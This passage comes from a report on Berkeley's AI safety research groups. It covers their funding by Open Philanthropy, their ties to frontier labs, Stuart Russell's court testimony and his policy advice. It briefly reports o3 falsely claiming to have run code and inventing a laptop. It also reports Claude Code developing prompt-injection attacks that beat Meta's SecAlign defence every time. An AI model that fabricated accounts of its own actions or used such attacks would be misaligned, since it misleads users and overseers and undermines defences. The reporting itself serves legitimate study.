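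They also tested how a model acquires this ability. They invented a rule connecting two nonsense words: if a person "dax" a city, the person "wug" the animal assigned to that city. They trained the model on "dax" facts and their "wug" consequences in different orders, then gave it new "dax" facts. The model could usually infer the new consequences if it had learned the facts first or the two mixed together. It did much worse if it had learned all the consequences first, though it had learned its training examples equally well. They propose that a model learns to look up a fact only if it has already learned the fact when it is trained on the consequence.

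To check this, they took the change in weights from the second half of training, when the model learned the consequences, and added it to another copy that had learned different facts. The average rank of the right conclusion from those facts improved from 9.13 to 1.13. A similar change from a model that had learned only the consequences improved it to just 8.38. The transferred change therefore included a general way of using facts, along with some memorised answers.

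The order experiment bears on the dispute over what tests can reveal, because two models can give the same answers to everything in their training data and still generalise differently if they saw it in a different order. Steinhardt hoped that examining a model's internals would show how it will generalise. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) gives this some support. It separates facts that a model can use for further inferences from "inert" ones that it can only repeat. Testing whether a simple linear probe could read a fact before further training predicted the fact's later usefulness better than testing whether the model could recall it.

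### Who joined whose work

ML Anthology lists 80 entries for Steinhardt, up to ICLR 2026. Seven have a co-author from CHAI's faculty, research staff or doctoral students, not counting Hendrycks: ETHICS, the two papers with Russell, three with Dragan and one with Lawrence Chan. An eighth, a 2025 paper on training models under weak supervision, has Cassidy Laidlaw, who led AssistanceZero, as a co-author.

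This count also excludes CHAI's affiliates, because Steinhardt is one and all his papers would otherwise qualify. Two other Berkeley affiliates have worked with him on similar subjects. Nika Haghtalab co-wrote a 2023 paper on why safety training fails to stop jailbreaks. Lijie Chen co-wrote *LatentQA*, the only 2026 paper on the list, which trains a language model to describe activations in ordinary language.

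Dragan's first paper with Steinhardt, in 2023, was on searching automatically for failures of large language models. They published two more in 2025, the paper on combining safe models and one on teaching models to describe their uncertainty. Chan's paper with Steinhardt, also from 2023, analysed the inner workings of small networks to explain "grokking", in which a network starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples. All of these papers study trained models. None of the 80 titles mentions an assistance game. Steinhardt did work on the theory of reward learning in a 2023 paper, but it had no co-authors from CHAI's core group.

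Individual careers followed the same direction. CHAI describes its alumnus Hendrycks's research as measuring how models perform in unforeseen situations and how well they match human values. He was doing this work with Steinhardt and Song. Chan, whose doctoral advisers were Dragan and Russell, studied interpretability at the nonprofit Redwood Research and by January 2023 was evaluating language models at METR. Russell listed two of Chan's working papers in CHAI's 2023 progress report, one on alignment from the perspective of deep learning and one comparing people with language models at predicting the next word. Daniel Filan, another of Russell's students, began studying how to understand what trained models have learned. He now manages research at MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. Others joined AI companies.

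CHAI's members thus mostly joined empirical work, bringing their questions about human values and deception but not the formal assistance game. The shared computing cluster made such projects easier. Agreement on policy did not depend on them, and Russell and Song both signed a 2024 article in *Science* on extreme risks from AI. One reason for the imbalance may be that working together on a benchmark or a probe requires few shared assumptions. Russell could help to test whether a model had understood a story without giving up his view that opaque networks are a poor foundation for safe AI. Steinhardt's group would have needed a model of how people behave to work on an assistance game, and CHAI itself found human behavior difficult to model even for building houses in Minecraft.

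An obvious experiment would use both traditions. Researchers can directly inspect AssistanceZero's uncertainty about a person's goal. A chat assistant's uncertainty about its user's goal, if it has any, is somewhere in its activations, and a probe might find it. Researchers could then check whether the assistant asks questions when it is unsure, and whether it stops deferring once it is confident, as the off-switch game predicts.

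## Grants and computing power, 2016 to 2026

An experiment of that kind would take researchers' time and a lot of computing power. CHAI and the empirical groups have relied on the same donor, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), for both. It is the largest known donor to CHAI and to Steinhardt's lab, and it has also paid for work by Song and Wagner.

The table below lists its main published AI safety grants to these researchers. Some of the money went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that hires staff and buys equipment for university research groups.

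| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | CHAI | $5,555,550 | Launch of the centre, over five years |
| July 2017 | BERI | $403,890 | BERI's own costs and its work with CHAI |
| October 2017 | Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan | $1,450,016 | Research on AI safety, over four years |
| January 2019 | BERI | $250,000 | Machine learning engineers for CHAI |
| 2019 | CHAI | $200,000 | Further support |
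| 2019 | Steinhardt | $1,111,000 | Students, over three years |
| November 2019 | BERI | $705,000 | Engineers and other support for CHAI, over two years |
| 2021 | CHAI | $11,955,246 | Renewal, over five years |
| 2021 | Song | $330,000 | Robustness to attack, over three years |
| 2021 | Wagner | $330,000 | Robustness to attack |
| 2021 | Aditi Raghunathan | $87,829 | Robustness to attack |
| 2021 | Steinhardt | $53,983 | Developing a course |
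| February 2022 | BERI | $1,126,160 | A computing cluster for CHAI |
| March 2022 | Hofvarpnir Studios | $1,443,540 | A cluster for Steinhardt's lab, shared with CHAI, over three years |
| After February 2022 | BERI | $500,000 | Interns at CHAI, over two years |
| Undated | Steinhardt | $100,000 | Running the lab |
| February 2025 | Dragan's InterACT Lab | $775,000 | Support for the lab |
| May 2025 | Steinhardt | $2,587,634 | Computing, over three years |

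### A centre and a set of projects

Open Philanthropy's three direct grants to CHAI total about $17.7 million, and the five BERI grants add nearly $3.0 million. The grants for Steinhardt, Song, Wagner and Raghunathan total about $6.0 million, including the cluster that CHAI shares. Open Philanthropy has therefore given CHAI more than three times as much as it has given the empirical groups.

The $2.2 million for Dragan and Levine, a Berkeley specialist in robot learning, is hard to assign to either side. Dragan helped found CHAI, but the money went to research outside the centre. According to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research*, she and Levine planned to study how a misspecified objective makes robots misbehave, a subject that researchers in both traditions claim as their own.

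The 2021 renewal gave CHAI about $2.4 million a year for five years, not tied to any single project. Open Philanthropy gave Song an average of $110,000 a year for three years to study one subject, adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". A centre with steady income can employ people whom no project grant would cover. Russell's *CHAI Progress Report May 2022* (2023) lists a full-time senior scientist and a full-time policy fellow, both hired in spring 2022, along with three new postdoctoral researchers and a workshop for over 200 people.

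Steinhardt's first grant falls somewhere in between. It provided about $370,000 a year, and Open Philanthropy let him assign students to robustness, value learning, the aggregation of preferences "and other areas of machine learning". Value learning and how to weigh different people's wishes were both on the list of topics for CHAI's launch.

### The funder's reasons

Open Philanthropy launched CHAI to help make AI safety an accepted part of machine learning, a goal that had little to do with assistance games. It thought a well-funded centre at a major university would help. It expected that students would find it easier to learn about the subject and perhaps make a career of it, and that researchers who already cared about it could spend more time on it. Open Philanthropy had also been looking into how earlier philanthropists built up academic fields, and had the impression that the successful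 attempts very often included paying for new centres.

The other reason was Russell, who had co-written one of the most widely used AI textbooks. Open Philanthropy knew of no mainstream academic of similar seniority who seemed as focused on the risks of advanced AI.

Russell did not plan to announce a centre unless he received a large gift. He had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, $280,000 from the US military research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation. Most of this was already committed or soon would be. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but competition was strong and a decision was months away, so Open Philanthropy chose not to wait. Open Philanthropy knew of nobody else who would consider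 giving substantial money soon.

Russell estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. The launch grant averaged $1.1 million a year, and the renewal covered only about a third of the $7 million. Open Philanthropy gave CHAI a 50% chance of both spending at least $2 million a year within two years and having a reasonably good reputation by then with at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

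The project grants had narrower aims. Levine and Dragan were each to spend about a fifth of their time on the work, with help from four graduate students. Open Philanthropy hoped that well-known researchers would draw younger ones into the field, and it let the grantees change direction during the grant. Open Philanthropy said it funded engineers for CHAI in 2019 after professors and students persuaded it that the centre could make more progress with them. The follow-up grant paid for another year of machine learning researchers on BERI's payroll, according to the grant description reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Collaboration (2019)*.

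### Two clusters

Anyone can send questions to a commercial language model, but researchers usually have to run their own copy of a model to record its activations or retrain it. Contrast-consistent search and propositional probes both use recorded activations. A large model needs several expensive processors at once, so a university group that wants to run many experiments has to rent them or own a cluster of linked computers for its members to share.

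In March 2022 Open Philanthropy paid Hofvarpnir Studios to build and maintain a computing cluster for Steinhardt's lab. Under Open Philanthropy's published terms, CHAI's researchers would use it too. This is the clearest case of one grant serving both traditions. Sharing the cluster made practical sense because one group could use the machines when the other left them idle between experiments, and a single team could maintain them.

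CHAI also got its own cluster. According to Open Philanthropy, the BERI grant of $1,126,160 was for an "in-house" cluster, other computing resources and a part-time administrator. Open Philanthropy seems to have paid for the two clusters within about a month of each other, based on the date in the table, which comes from a reference in the later grant for interns. It has not explained why CHAI needed both. No one has published how the groups divide the shared machines or which experiments ran on them.

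Open Philanthropy's grants to Steinhardt come to about $5.3 million, and three quarters of that was for computing, through the shared cluster and the 2025 purchase. The BERI cluster accounts for only about 5% of CHAI's total, although the centre could also buy computing out of its general grants. The difference fits the groups' work, since proving a theorem about the off-switch game takes little beyond a mathematician's salary, while a lab that studies trained models has to keep buying hardware as the models grow.

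The 2025 grant also continues some of the sharing of computing power. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* lists Steinhardt, his graduate students and "UC Berkeley affiliates" as users. (Good Ventures is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants.) CHAI's members may be among those affiliates, but unlike the 2022 description, this one does not name the centre.

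### Other donors

Open Philanthropy provided about 95% of CHAI's known institutional funding up to June 2022. EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* lists more than $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy, almost $780,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and just over $120,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. In 2021, Effective Altruism Funds' Long-Term Future Fund gave CHAI $48,000 to hire research engineers, according to EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021).

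These figures leave out private gifts. Russell's 2023 report describes CHAI as "supported by gifts from independent donors", and CHAI's *Donate* directs cheques to the UC Berkeley Foundation, but neither names any donors. Russell's report mentions no award from his 2016 application to the National Science Foundation, though the agency paid for the 2022 workshop on provably safe AI. Some support goes to individuals, such as Rachel Freedman, a doctoral student at CHAI who won a fellowship in 2024 from an outside programme for research on cooperation between AI systems, according to CHAI's *Rachel Freedman selected as inaugural Cooperative AI Fellow* (2024).

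Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt have also funded both sides through AI2050, a programme with a budget of $125 million over five years. Schmidt Futures launched it in February 2022 and chose Russell as one of the first five fellows, for work on probabilistic programming. Schmidt Futures (2022) later chose Raghunathan and Hadfield-Menell, the first author of CHAI's founding papers, after both had left for other universities. Schmidt Sciences (2024) named Steinhardt and Hendrycks among the 2023 early-career fellows, who could each receive up to $300,000 over two years.

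A later Schmidt programme suits the empirical groups better. In February 2025 Schmidt Sciences put $10 million into 27 projects, an average of $370,000 each. In *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025), Schmidt Sciences asks for concrete methods of testing and evaluating large language models. Song's work fits that description much better than a proof about an ideal assistant does. Granted AI, a directory of grants, lists Song among the recipients. The programme also offers computing power from Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety and access to OpenAI's models.

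Song and Wagner probably have other income, because government agencies and companies have long sponsored computer security research. Foundations' announcements do not cover such money, so their $330,000 grants are only a minimum for their funding and cannot be used to judge how much either group depends on Open Philanthropy.

Steinhardt's largest budget may now be outside the university. Transluce set out to raise $11 million in a single year, about twice everything Open Philanthropy has listed for his Berkeley lab since 2019. It hoped to get $2 million of this through Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support, but Steinhardt's account there has shown only four donations of $10,000 and one of $250, about 2% of that target. In Manifund's *Transluce*, the laboratory planned to spend 60% of new money on expanding its existing research, including ten times as much computing.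 It already earned about 20% of its funding from clients, including the European Union's AI Office, and wanted donations so that it could still put the public interest first when commercial incentives conflicted with it. In *Our Purpose*, Transluce thanks Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures, among others.

### One funder and two agendas

If one donor pays for both traditions, its opinions could limit what either of them studies. Researchers who expect to apply again have a reason to choose subjects the donor likes and to be careful about criticising it. The funding also involves few people. Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy investigated the grants to Steinhardt, to Levine and Dragan, and to BERI for CHAI from 2017 to 2019, and he investigated Song's with a colleague. Steinhardt had worked for Open Philanthropy, according to his Schmidt Sciences profile.

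There is little sign that the money determined what the researchers believed. The paper that introduced CHAI's central game appeared in June 2016, two months before the launch grant. Steinhardt helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* three years before his first grant in the table, and Song's team was putting stickers on stop signs to fool image classifiers four years before hers. In each case Open Philanthropy chose people who were already doing the work. It also set loose terms and supported competing approaches, which suggests it wasn't trying to impose a single view.

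Open Philanthropy's influence is easier to see in who got money and how much. It said it valued Russell partly for his attention to "the specific risks we are most focused on". An equally good researcher who thought those risks unlikely would presumably have had a weaker case for funding. Without the launch grant, CHAI might not exist, and Steinhardt's students would have had fewer models to analyze. A list of grants doesn't include the proposals Open Philanthropy turned down, or those nobody wrote because no one would fund them.

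CHAI would have had less money in 2016 without Open Philanthropy, which could find no second large donor. Ten years later, the field still depends heavily on the same source. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Coefficient Giving supports, runs on a $36 million grant. The grants in the table above total $29 million. Stan also reported that the next wave of funding depends on two stock market listings by AI companies. If so, safety researchers' budgets will rise and fall with the value of the companies whose models they test.

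### Whether CHAI's grant was renewed

CHAI's five-year grant dates from 2021, so it was due to run out in 2026. Public records do not show whether Coefficient Giving renewed it. In November 2025, Open Philanthropy's list of Berkeley grants included no award to CHAI after 2021, although it did include the 2025 grants to Steinhardt and Dragan and $739,866 for another Berkeley team's software engineering benchmark. This could mean that the donor had come to prefer smaller projects on existing models, but it could equally mean that CHAI still had money and did not need to apply.

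Open Philanthropy has changed the grant amount at least once, in April 2024. That update probably added about $600,000, since the current total for CHAI is that much higher than the one EA Forum recorded in June 2022. The table's figure for interns comes from the original listing of the grant in Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative CHAI Internships*, and may have changed too.

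CHAI was still active in June 2026, when it held its tenth annual workshop, but it could have paid for the workshop with the last of the old grant or with gifts from other donors. The latest annual report on its website covers the year to May 2023 and has no budget, so an outsider can't tell how much CHAI spends, how much it has left, or who would replace $2.4 million a year if Coefficient Giving stopped funding it.

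## Relations with the frontier labs

AI companies decide who may test a model before its release and whether outsiders can see its weights. They also hire many of the people Berkeley trains. The empirical groups have worked with company researchers since 2016. CHAI's director has become one of the best-known academic critics of these companies, although one of CHAI's founders and several of its students now work on safety there.

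### Co-authors and benchmarks

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 agenda Steinhardt helped write, was largely an industry paper. Three of its six authors worked at Google and one at OpenAI. Its first author, Dario Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic and is its chief executive. Another author, Paul Christiano, led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Steinhardt also worked for OpenAI earlier in his career, according to the introduction to his interview in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*.

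The 2021 agenda again had authors from Google and OpenAI. The Google author, Nicholas Carlini, had earned his doctorate under Wagner, and he moved to Anthropic in 2025.

A benchmark lets a university group influence companies without any agreement between them. OpenAI's technical report for GPT-4, released in March 2023, gave the model's MMLU score as 86.4%. Companies now report CyberGym scores too. But the company usually runs the test itself, decides how much computing power to give the model, and can leave out a result it dislikes. And because MMLU measures knowledge, a company can raise its score without making the model safer.

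Companies have been more directly involved in Wagner's work on prompt injection. Meta researchers helped write the SecAlign paper, and Meta later released Meta-SecAlign-70B, a large language model trained with the method. The partnership gave Wagner's group a realistic model to protect, and because Meta published the weights, anyone could try to break the defence. *Featured Research*, a listing of new AI papers, describes a March 2026 project called Claudini, in which Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code developed new attacks on language models. These attacks succeeded every time against Meta's model, compared with 56% of the time for the best earlier method.

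Hendrycks has had the most formal ties. When Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI in July 2023, it named Hendrycks as an adviser. He took a salary of one dollar and no shares. In 2024 he became an adviser to Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, also for one dollar. The token salaries removed the most obvious financial conflict, though an adviser still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Devin Kim, who took charge of research at Hendrycks's nonprofit in June 2026, came from xAI. Hendrycks had left Berkeley before he took either post, so these ties belong to him and his nonprofit, not to the university.

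### Testing a model before release

Transluce, Steinhardt's nonprofit laboratory, needed OpenAI's cooperation to test o3 before the model's release in April 2025. Transluce documented o3's false claims about running code but could not explain them, because it could only talk to the model and had no way to examine its training.

OpenAI therefore controlled how much of the question Transluce could answer. Any company in this position can also respond to an unwelcome report by withholding early access to its next model. Transluce did publish an unflattering result about o3, which is some evidence that early access had not kept it from criticizing OpenAI. A finding serious enough to delay a release would be a harder test of its independence.

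### CHAI's people at Google and OpenAI

Anca Dragan, a CHAI founder, holds the most senior company post. She is director of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind and an associate professor at Berkeley, according to FAR.AI's profile, *Anca Dragan*. She has published with both Russell and Steinhardt, so she links both Berkeley traditions to a frontier lab.

Two of CHAI's doctoral students went to OpenAI. One, Sam Toyer, studied under Russell from 2018 to 2024 and then joined OpenAI's model safety team. CHAI's page *Sam Toyer* describes his interest as making agents that can infer their owners' preferences and act on them, which is close to the definition of an assistance game.

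Micah Carroll is on OpenAI's safety team and on leave from his Berkeley doctorate, according to MATS's *Micah Carroll*. At Berkeley he studied the problem of machines that can change what people want, which Russell had listed as unsolved. On his website, Carroll describes work on how contact with AI systems, including recommender systems, changes people's preferences, values and beliefs. At OpenAI he works on deception, on supervising systems whose work people struggle to check, and on keeping models easy to monitor. In March 2026 he co-authored an OpenAI paper on how far one kind of alignment training carries over to new situations.

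Both men continued to work on CHAI's questions at OpenAI, but that does not mean the company has adopted assistance games. Carroll's current research topics would fit just as well in Steinhardt's group, and he can now study them on models that no university has built.

### Russell's evidence in Musk v. OpenAI

Russell testified against OpenAI in 2026 as the AI safety expert for Musk's lawyers. Musk, who had helped found the company, had sued it and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of breaking a promise to keep it a nonprofit.

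Russell answered questions under oath before the trial, on 2 December 2025. As quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he argued that people would accept a risk of extinction from AI of about 1 in 100 million per year, comparable to the risk from asteroids. He said that none of the estimates from AI executives and other experts suggested the real risk was anywhere near that low. He also described conversations with the chief executive of Google DeepMind, who told him that the companies "were in a race that they couldn't pull out of". Russell is therefore distant from the companies despite having contact with the people who run them.

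OpenAI tried to keep Russell out of the trial. Local News Matters reported that at a hearing in March 2026, OpenAI's lawyers accepted his academic credentials but called his opinions personal views without an adequate scientific basis. They objected most strongly to an estimate they attributed to him, a 1% to 3% chance of catastrophe in each of the next ten years, which is a cumulative chance of about 10% to 26% over the decade. Musk's lawyers replied that they had cited industry leaders' estimates only to support Russell's view that there was a risk.

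Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled on his four opinions in the United States District Court, Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026).

| Russell's opinion | Ruling |
|---|---|
| AI is a powerful and transformative technology | Admitted |
| Without more investment and progress in understanding and controlling it, AI poses substantial risks of misuse, malfunction and effects on whole systems | Admitted |
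| Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI) despite the risks | Admitted |
| If people do not deal with the risks adequately, they could become catastrophic | Excluded |

The judge excluded the last opinion because it relied on other people's probabilities, which Russell had not analysed and, as Musk's side confirmed, did not adopt as his own. She also thought such unsupported numbers could unfairly prejudice the jury. Russell had offered no opinion on OpenAI's own safety practices, and OpenAI argued that this made his evidence irrelevant. The judge disagreed because the general risks of AI and the incentives behind it were relevant to Musk's claim that the company had put profit before its charitable purpose.

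At the trial, Russell spoke about present harms as well as future ones. SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial* lists racial and gender discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation, and emotional attachments to chatbots that draw some users into psychosis. He told the court that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big advantage and a growing lead, and that this "winner take all" contest itself threatened humanity.

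This criticism concerned the industry's incentives, and it applied to xAI as much as to OpenAI. The judge remarked that Musk was building a company in the same field despite the risks he described. Russell's main argument was consistent with what he had said for years. Although he worked outside the companies, he had a financial connection to their rivalry, because Musk, the founder of xAI, was paying him $5,000 an hour to give evidence against OpenAI.

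The jury rejected Musk's claims on 18 May 2026 after two hours of deliberation. According to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, it did not rule on the merits because Musk had sued too late. The verdict therefore does not show whether the jurors found Russell persuasive.

### The interview of October 2026

The companies' own staff were soon making similar criticisms. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and said that neither company was acting responsibly. A few days later Amodei called for companies and countries to cooperate to "pace" the development of the most advanced AI, partly by letting more outsiders observe it. Franzen (2026) recounts both events in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* but thinks people who use AI to harm others are a greater danger than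 AI that kills everyone.

OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Russell welcomed the decision, telling The Information, "I think it's about time," but did not treat it as a sign that the company would solve the problem with a better version. In the same interview, he called perfect alignment with human goals unattainable and said he regretted the term. According to InternetUA, he also rejected the idea that developers could align a system once and then leave it to run.

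That criticism applies to how companies release models as well as to the models themselves. A developer that tests for alignment before release and then declares the product safe treats alignment as something it can finish, whereas in an assistance game the machine keeps learning while it is in use.

Russell also criticised the Anthropic leadership's proposal for a slowdown. Amodei's plan asked the companies to agree to more observation, but Russell did not want safety to depend on their consent. He wanted governments to require certification before a model went on sale, as they do for passenger aircraft.

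### What each method needs from a company

The two Berkeley traditions would lose very different amounts if the companies stopped cooperating.

| Research | What it requires | How a company could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| A proof about the off-switch game | Nothing from a company | It could not |
| Running CyberGym on a released model | The ability to send tasks to the model | By restricting who may use the model |
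| Reading a model's activations | A copy of its weights, or special access to it | By keeping the weights private |
| Testing a model before release | The company's permission | By refusing |
| Finding what in its training caused a fault | Training data and records | By keeping them private |

Steinhardt gave a small example of why a model's answers are not enough to show what it has learned. When he asked a model about himself, it replied that it knew nothing about him, but its internal representation of UC Berkeley was active. He concluded that the model had learned where he worked but left this out of its answer, perhaps because its developers had trained it to avoid false statements.

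Researchers can make this kind of discovery freely on models with published weights, as Feng, Russell and Steinhardt did. The best commercial models are usually closed, and a university can make up for having smaller models more easily than for lacking access. In the Schmidt Sciences interview, Steinhardt asked for better open models that scientists could experiment on, and for companies to disclose more about what their closed models can do. He did not think a university needed a model as large as the one it was studying. Describing neurons is a narrow task with plenty of data, so a smaller model trained only for that can do it better than a general chatbot.

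Theory has a different weakness, since the companies can ignore it. CHAI's researchers can prove a result about assistance games without anyone's permission, but the result doesn't affect a product until an AI company rebuilds part of its training process. So far the companies have preferred reinforcement learning from human feedback. The OpenAI Foundation says Christiano contributed foundational work to that method, and he led OpenAI's alignment research while CHAI was developing its alternative.

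His position probably helped, but it can't be the whole explanation. At the time, nobody could solve assistance games large enough to be useful, so a theorist inside OpenAI would have had the same difficulty. AssistanceZero removed part of that difficulty in 2025, so if the companies continue to ignore assistance games, impracticality will be a less convincing excuse.

### Inside or outside

Anthropic has made the strongest case against keeping a distance from the labs. In a 2023 statement of its views on safety, it argued that some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that researchers will struggle to make progress without such systems. Some safety methods also work only on large models. If Anthropic is right, a university group confined to older or smaller models may spend years on outdated problems and miss the important ones.

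The argument also justifies Anthropic's business, so it deserves careful examination, but the evidence from Berkeley supports part of it. Pan and colleagues found that their agents' worst behaviour appeared only above a certain size, and Transluce could not have discovered that o3 made up a laptop by studying an older model that did not do so. The argument does not establish that safety researchers have to be lab employees, because an outsider with good access could have made either discovery.

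Alex Turner makes the opposing case from experience. He was a postdoctoral researcher at CHAI before joining Google DeepMind, where he tried and failed to stop Google from signing an AI contract with the Pentagon. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (July 2026), he concludes that powerful people and institutions failed to keep their promises about AI ethics under pressure. On this view, employees have little power to change a company from within when it has a strong reason to do something else.

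Turner's defeat over a military contract shows that Google's management makes the final decision, though not that it interferes with safety researchers' findings. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports another example of management's control. In August 2026 Google was moving its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to its global affairs division. Critics feared that the team would lose independence, access and some of its ability to detect threats. A team that works inside a company to have access to its models can lose that access when managers reorganise.

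In September 2026 Christiano joined the boards of OpenAI and its nonprofit foundation, as well as the foundation's safety and security committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). This latest post may give him more power than an employee would have, because a director can question decisions that employees have to accept. It is too early to tell whether he will change any of those decisions.

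Outsiders do not always speak up either. Russell co-founded the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Turner talked to him at its conference, where he had hoped to mobilise prominent researchers while the Pentagon was putting pressure on Anthropic. In a heading in his essay, Turner renames the organisation the "International Association of Silence on the Ethics of AI". He anticipates the reply that the people he criticises may have been saving their political capital for something else, which is reasonable but is also how employees explain their silence.

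For research on current models, the best arrangement is probably the one Steinhardt asks for, in which outsiders get much better access and remain free to publish. The arrangement would have to prevent companies from withdrawing access after a bad result, which voluntary testing before release does not do.

### A difference between people

Researchers from both CHAI and the empirical groups have worked for frontier labs. Steinhardt worked for OpenAI, then founded an independent laboratory to examine its models and others. Dragan helped to found CHAI and now directs safety research at Google DeepMind. Toyer studied under Russell and joined one of the companies Russell criticises, while Carlini studied under Wagner and has worked for two of them. Neither CHAI nor the empirical groups have a common policy on joining the labs that would explain these choices.

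Russell mostly speaks for himself when he publicly opposes the labs. He is senior enough to be heard without a company's help, and his research does not require early access to its models. A doctoral student studying why the newest model deceives people has neither advantage in any of the Berkeley groups.

The groups' methods create a lasting difference in how much they depend on the frontier labs. If all the labs stopped cooperating, CHAI could continue its work on assistance games almost unchanged. Steinhardt's group would be limited to models already released, and its findings would become less relevant with each new model it could not examine.

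## Advice to governments and public campaigns

A government can order AI companies to give researchers access that researchers now have to negotiate for, and it can stop a company from selling a model. Researchers from both Berkeley traditions have advised governments on using these powers, but disagree about what someone has to show before a government steps in.

### CHAI's meetings and the EU AI Act

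In CHAI's progress report of May 2023, Russell listed contacts with more than a dozen countries and international bodies, nearly all from that year. In Washington he met a congressman, State Department officials and the staff of three senators, including Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader. In London he advised the Foreign Office on existential risk and attended a meeting at 10 Downing Street. He worked with officials at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, to revise its definitions of AI. He also had several calls with negotiators of the European Union's AI Act.

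Many of the other entries concern autonomous weapons. Russell spoke about them at summits in The Hague and Costa Rica and at talks in Geneva, and gave evidence to a committee of the House of Lords. He wants governments to ban weapons that can decide to kill people. His campaign doesn't depend much on CHAI's theory, because he would presumably object to such a weapon even if its designers had specified its objective perfectly.

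A list of Russell's meetings doesn't show whether he changed anyone's mind. The progress report claims one specific result, that his involvement was "instrumental" in elevating recommender systems to "high-risk" in the AI Act. However, the law the EU adopted does not classify recommender systems as high-risk.

The Act places extra duties on providers of AI systems for certain sensitive uses, most of which are listed in its Annex III. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add the recommender systems that the largest social media platforms use to select their users' posts (Amendment 740 on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database). This would have suited CHAI well, because the draft law required providers of high-risk systems to document what each system was designed to optimise. But the amendment was only the Parliament's negotiating position, and negotiators dropped it. The relevant heading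 in the final list covers only courts and elections (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Annex III*). A neighbouring amendment, on AI intended to influence how people vote, became law almost word for word.

CHAI's report, dated 31 May 2023, described a proposal as if it were settled, two weeks before the Parliament voted. Russell may have helped bring that proposal about. He told the US Senate that he had given the Act's early drafters extensive analysis and advised members of the Parliament, but this is his own account. An amendment to the Act has since delayed the high-risk rules, giving providers of stand-alone systems until 2 December 2027 to comply, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*.

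Russell's claim that recommender systems make their users more predictable rested on theory and simulations. He told the Senate that researchers could not test the claim on a large scale because the platforms were too secretive, and he asked for a law giving researchers access.

CHAI's Jonathan Stray and others filed a brief in a US Supreme Court case about whether platforms are legally responsible for what their algorithms recommend. They argued that a platform's liability should depend on whether it contributed to harm, not on the type of algorithm it used. Stray's rule would apply after someone had suffered harm, whereas Russell usually wants the government to act before a product goes on sale.

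### Russell's case for approval before release

Russell explained his position most fully in written testimony, published by CHAI, for a Senate hearing in July 2023. He compared AI with aircraft, medicines and nuclear power, where providers have to show that a product meets safety criteria before they sell or use it. He wanted the same requirement for AI, and wrote "If that's not possible, so be it" about the possibility that providers could not meet it.

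His proposals included:

- licences for AI providers, and a register of their hardware, software and possibly their largest training runs;
- a new federal agency that could write rules without waiting for Congress;
- immediate withdrawal of any system that copied itself, broke into other computers, defamed real people or gave guidance on making biological weapons;
- a reliable way to shut down a system and all its copies;
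- a right to know whether one is dealing with a person or a machine.

Much of his evidence could have come from the empirical groups. He told the senators about pictures that fool image classifiers and about the amateur who beat a superhuman Go program. He gave less attention to the theory of assistance games, which he listed among several promising lines of research. He admitted in a footnote that it was far from ready to be a template that the law could require developers to follow.

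In March 2023 Russell also signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. According to the World Economic Forum, he said the letter was a response to the gap between fast technical progress and slow regulation, and did not call for a ban on AI research. Two months later he signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hendrycks's nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, had organised the statement, so one of the best-known warnings about future AI came from the empirical side.

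In October 2025 Russell signed another public statement, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could build superintelligence safely. Russell said this was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures.

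Russell has argued the same case at the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Stellar Moments, a summary of his question session there, reports that he wanted "red lines" that AI systems must not cross. Governments would enforce them by approving systems in advance rather than by fining companies after harm. To show that safety rules can help an industry, he gave the example of early household electricity, which often caused fires and electrocutions. Insurers set up Underwriters Laboratories to certify electrical products, and he thought that without it people would have been much slower to adopt electricity.

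Russell's warnings were blunter by 2026. Bove (2026) reported in February that he accused the big technology companies of gambling with the future of the human species. In June he called for licences and minimum safety standards in a *Guardian* column. According to AI Brief's *Stuart Russell warns AI regulation may wait for disaster* (2026), he wanted these to apply before companies built frontier systems as well as before they released them. In 2023 he had put more weight on approval before release.

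### Song's case for evidence

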